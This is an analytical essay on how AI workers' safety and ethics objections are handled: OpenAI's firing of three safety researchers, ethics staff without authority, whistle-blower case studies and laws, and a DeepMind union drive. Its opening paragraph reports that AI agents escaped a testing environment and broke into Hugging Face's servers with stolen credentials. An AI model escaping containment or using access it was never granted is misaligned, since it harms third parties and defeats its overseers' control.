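In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company answered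 with an internal memo and a public statement.

The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), carried by ABC News. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

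As in Gebru's dispute, the company cites a professional failing and the researchers say the real reason was their safety or ethics work. Unlike Google, OpenAI does not deny firing them. Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI had invited METR in, so talking to METR can hardly have been misconduct in itself, but someone whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can still share more than the rules allow.

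An outsider cannot decide between the two accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied, and OpenAI has not been specific about either. Gebru's critics and supporters had more evidence, because her paper eventually appeared and anyone could judge whether it was good enough to publish. At OpenAI the evidence is confidential, so the company largely controls what outsiders can learn.

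In their letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them. An employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding the same mistake, and may decide it is safer to talk to outside evaluators no more than necessary.

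## The proposed remedies and how they have fared

Ryan and colleagues recommend changes inside companies and new institutions outside them. Each addresses a different reason an employee's moral objection might have no effect.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Ethics education and training | Practitioners do not know how to act on their values |
| Ethics officers, ethics committees and audits | The company has no internal channel for concerns |
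| Independent ombudsmen and an outside watchdog | The internal channel fails |
| Whistle-blowing organisations and legal protection | Employees fear retaliation |

The argument for training rests on a comparison with the law. Some workshop participants focused on their legal duties because that was easiest and they were afraid of getting into trouble. Ryan and colleagues infer that people would follow ethical principles more readily if companies made them as concrete as laws. But even if a code of conduct is as clear as a law, people have no reason to fear breaking it if nobody enforces it.

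Ryan and colleagues adopt a scheme by Brey and colleagues for raising concerns internally. An employee could take a concern to an ethics leader in the same department, to one elsewhere in the company, to the ethics officer, or to someone appointed from outside. Ryan and colleagues also recommend internal and external audits in the abstract, but they do not explain in the discussion who would carry them out or what would happen to a company that failed one.

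If management still does not listen, an ombudsman could investigate and a whistle-blowing organisation could inform the public. The paper does not specify the ombudsman's powers. An ombudsman who can demand documents and halt a product helps an employee far more than one who can only write a critical report.

Ryan and colleagues also quote Gebru's view that without labour protection, whistle-blower protection and anti-discrimination laws, the work of ethicists in large companies is "fundamentally going to be superficial". If she is right, remedies inside companies depend on these legal protections, and governments should put them in place first.

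### The limits of individual conscience

Ryan and colleagues do not think an employee's conscience should always prevail. They warn practitioners against relying only on their own morals, because a practitioner may rank values differently from the society that will use the product, and so build a bias into it. They want practitioners to discuss ethical decisions with others and to consult sources such as AI ethics policies.

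A disagreement between two participants in the paper's workshops about how much choice users want illustrates the danger. If one of them had designed a product's privacy settings alone, the choices available to users would have depended on which participant it was.

The warning applies best to an employee who quietly builds a personal preference into a system. It applies less to one who refuses to work on the system, since the company can usually find a replacement, or to one who reports a problem and leaves the decision to others. Managers' values can also differ from society's, and managers have more power to act on theirs.

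Maven is a harder case because a supporter of the programme could argue that an elected government, rather than 3,000 employees of one company, should decide how a country defends itself. The employees could reply that they were only declining to help, and that the Pentagon could still hire another company. This reply would be weaker if only one company could supply the technology, because its employees' refusal would then amount to a veto, but in 2026 the Pentagon had several willing suppliers.

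### Applying the remedies to known cases

One workshop participant argued with an employer for six months about flawed research. More training would have done little for the participant, though training the managers might have helped. An ethics committee could have helped if it had the authority to overrule whoever wanted to keep using the data. An ombudsman might have done better, because an outside expert can check whether research is sound.

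Gebru needed neither training nor an internal ethics team, since she already led one. An independent reviewer could have judged whether her paper was good enough to publish. But if Google could ignore the verdict, a favorable one would only have given her supporters another argument.

The Maven contract was legal, so a law that protects people who report violations might not have covered its opponents. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google could have avoided the dispute by giving employees more say in the decision. This would have required managers to be willing to drop the contract if employees objected. In 2026 Google's managers signed the new Pentagon deal even though they knew about the objections to it.

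Training, ethics officers and committees all depend on the employer's consent, because the employer pays for them, decides what they may do and can abolish them. They can still help when managers want to behave well but lack information. Legal protection can shift power to employees, because an employer that breaks the law may face penalties. However, a law against retaliation protects employees who object to a project but does not stop the project, which takes a regulator, a court or enough pressure on the company.

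### Ethics staff without authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* uses 25 interviews to show how internal ethics roles work in practice. Twenty-one interviewees were mainly current or former ethics workers, and four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the study may underrepresent the most tightly controlled companies.

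The ethics workers generally could not order changes before a product's launch. A former ethics worker at a large company said sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. Product teams often consulted the ethics workers after training a model, when a serious criticism would cause a delay. Consultations at the design stage went better, and several interviewees wanted management to require early reviews.

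Companies also judged teams by numerical targets such as revenue or monthly users. One intern had to find evidence that a platform would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by limiting the activity that caused it, but never saw any that was strong enough. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on; the same intern had three bosses in three months.

Some ethics workers adapted by avoiding talk of ethics. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them "make a better product". This can work when the ethical choice also improves the product. But several interviewees described cases where the right solution was to leave AI out of a feature, and the team launching that feature is unlikely to see that as an improvement.

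The study also suggests that ethics officers may need as much protection as the employees who bring them complaints. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to become a whistle-blower if a problem surfaced around a launch, and he had "no protections in place". Interviewees thought that people from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure, and many mentioned Gebru as an example.

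Audits have a similar weakness. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* cites a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure may exaggerate the problem, since it would include an auditor whose client ignored one suggestion out of fifty. It does show that an audit can leave the final decision with the company.

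### What happens to whistle-blowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined what happened to people who reported wrongdoing in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistle-blowers. They used interviews and press reports to fill in 58 details about each case.

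Between 57 and 67 per cent of the 30 whistle-blowers suffered retaliation, depending on whether cases where the facts are unknown are counted as retaliation. Between 20 and 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistle-blowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent.

These figures support Ryan and colleagues' concern about retaliation, but they are not good estimates of the risk to an ordinary employee. The lists contain well-known cases, and retaliation may have helped make them well known. The lists also leave out people whose reports had no effect and people too frightened to report. Beri and Baker acknowledge both problems.

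Half of the whistle-blowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their final report to an outsider. This suggests that many whistle-blowers try the approved channel first, and it fits Ryan and colleagues' view that employees need an external route when the internal one fails.

Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated government office for AI whistle-blowers, which would accept anonymous reports, give advice and pay rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, already pays whistle-blowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties resulting from their reports. In its 2024 financial year the SEC received about 25,000 reports and rewarded 47 people, so an AI office would need enough staff to find the useful reports. Such rewards also require a penalty, which a government can usually impose only if a company has broken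 a rule. The office would therefore help someone who discovers a concealed safety violation much more than someone who objects to a lawful military contract.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative supports people who want to report concerns about AI companies. It has collected six cases of named whistle-blowers at AI and large technology companies, including Gebru and Haugen, and 16 cases of insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists. All six named whistle-blowers tried internal channels first, and in each case the company later changed something.

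Six successes out of six is less encouraging than it sounds, because AIWI selected its 22 cases from more than 70, did not ask the companies for their side, and counts very different results as change. Google ended Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after Jack Poulson resigned and campaigned against it. After Shane Jones complained about violent and sexual pictures from Microsoft's image generator, the company updated some safety features but kept the product on the market. Google reorganised its AI ethics work after Gebru left, a much smaller step than accepting her criticism.

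The personal results were also mixed. Three of the six founded organisations that work on AI accountability. Legal protection only partly helped Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 but was still unemployed when AIWI described his case.

Anonymity reduces these risks but does not remove them. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages, email and documents, and used it to identify which employees had access to leaked information. An anonymous channel run by the employer may therefore reassure people less than one run by a regulator.

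### Laws for AI whistle-blowers

When Ryan and colleagues called for stronger protection, no major jurisdiction had a whistle-blower law specifically for AI. California passed one in 2025 as part of SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on how they are handling the report.

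These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a small part of the group Ryan and colleagues mean by "AI practitioner". An older California law protects employees in general when they report a breach of the law. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR, which was involved in the OpenAI dispute. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it offers little protection to employees who object to a lawful Pentagon contract.

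A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could report to a regulator, Congress or a supervisor, and those who suffered unlawful retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill was still a proposal in 2026, according to AIWI.

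Under this bill, a danger can be reportable even if the company has broken no law. That would help some safety researchers, but it might not have helped the Maven signatories, whose main objection was to taking part in war.

In the European Union, the AI Act has extended the general Whistleblower Directive since 2 August 2026 to people who report breaches of the act. The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. If an employer dismisses someone after a protected report, the employer must prove under the directive that it had another good reason. Such a rule matters in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissals. But the AI Act does not cover AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so European law also leaves a gap in an area where some of the best-known value conflicts have occurred.

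Employment contracts can discourage criticism as well. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing an agreement not to criticise the company, and risked about $2 million in shares, which AIWI puts at 85 per cent of his family's wealth. At DeepMind, Sofia Liguori had signed a contract that barred her for life from disparaging the company. She was prepared to lose her job over her activism, but *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she considered a lawsuit from Google a much more serious risk.

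She criticised Google publicly anyway after resigning. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Breese credits Liguori with helping to bring this about, which is plausible given the timing. The promise helps people who have already left, but current employees still have to rely on whistle-blower law, internal channels or one another.

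### The union campaign at DeepMind

Ryan and colleagues do not discuss trade unions as a remedy. On 5 May 2026, eight days after Google signed its Pentagon deal, employees at DeepMind's London office asked the company to recognise two trade unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said the workers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

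Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* lists three more specific demands: that Google restore its ban on developing AI weapons and mass-surveillance tools, establish independent ethics oversight, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The first resembles the promise Google made after Maven, and the second resembles the outside bodies that Ryan and colleagues propose. But a union could try to put these demands into an agreement that management cannot simply remove from a website.

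A union also partly addresses the warning about individual conscience, because its members have to discuss their demands and vote on them. The union would still represent only DeepMind's staff, whose values may differ from the wider public's.

*Google DeepMind Workers in UK Launch Union Bid Over Military AI Deals* (Particle.news) reports that DeepMind employees in the CWU voted 98 per cent in favour of the bid. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage. Both statements can be true, since the union's members had voted and the staff as a whole had not. The bid would cover about 1,000 people, but the percentage alone does not show how many of them supported it. Union members are also more likely than their colleagues to want a union recognised.

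Google refused voluntary recognition on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a Google spokesperson described the request as a bid to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", leaving out the military work that had prompted the campaign.

That description follows British law. A union can win recognition through a statutory procedure even if the employer objects, but it then has a right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The employer must agree to include other subjects. Employees told Steinhorn for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that DeepMind was using this argument to keep contracts and technologies out of any negotiations. The union could therefore win its ballot and still need Google's consent to discuss the right to refuse military projects.

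It would have other ways to apply pressure. The organisers had mentioned protests and research strikes in May, and Steinhorn argues that DeepMind's researchers are unusually hard to replace. Her newsletter is sympathetic to the campaign and her sources support it, but her argument is reasonable. A strike by a few dozen researchers would have much less effect than one by most of the office, so turnout in the ballot matters for more than the legal result.

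The law has meanwhile made recruitment easier. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices. The DeepMind ballot had not taken place by 1 December. The proposed bargaining unit then had about 1,200 employees, and the organisers hoped that more than half would vote.
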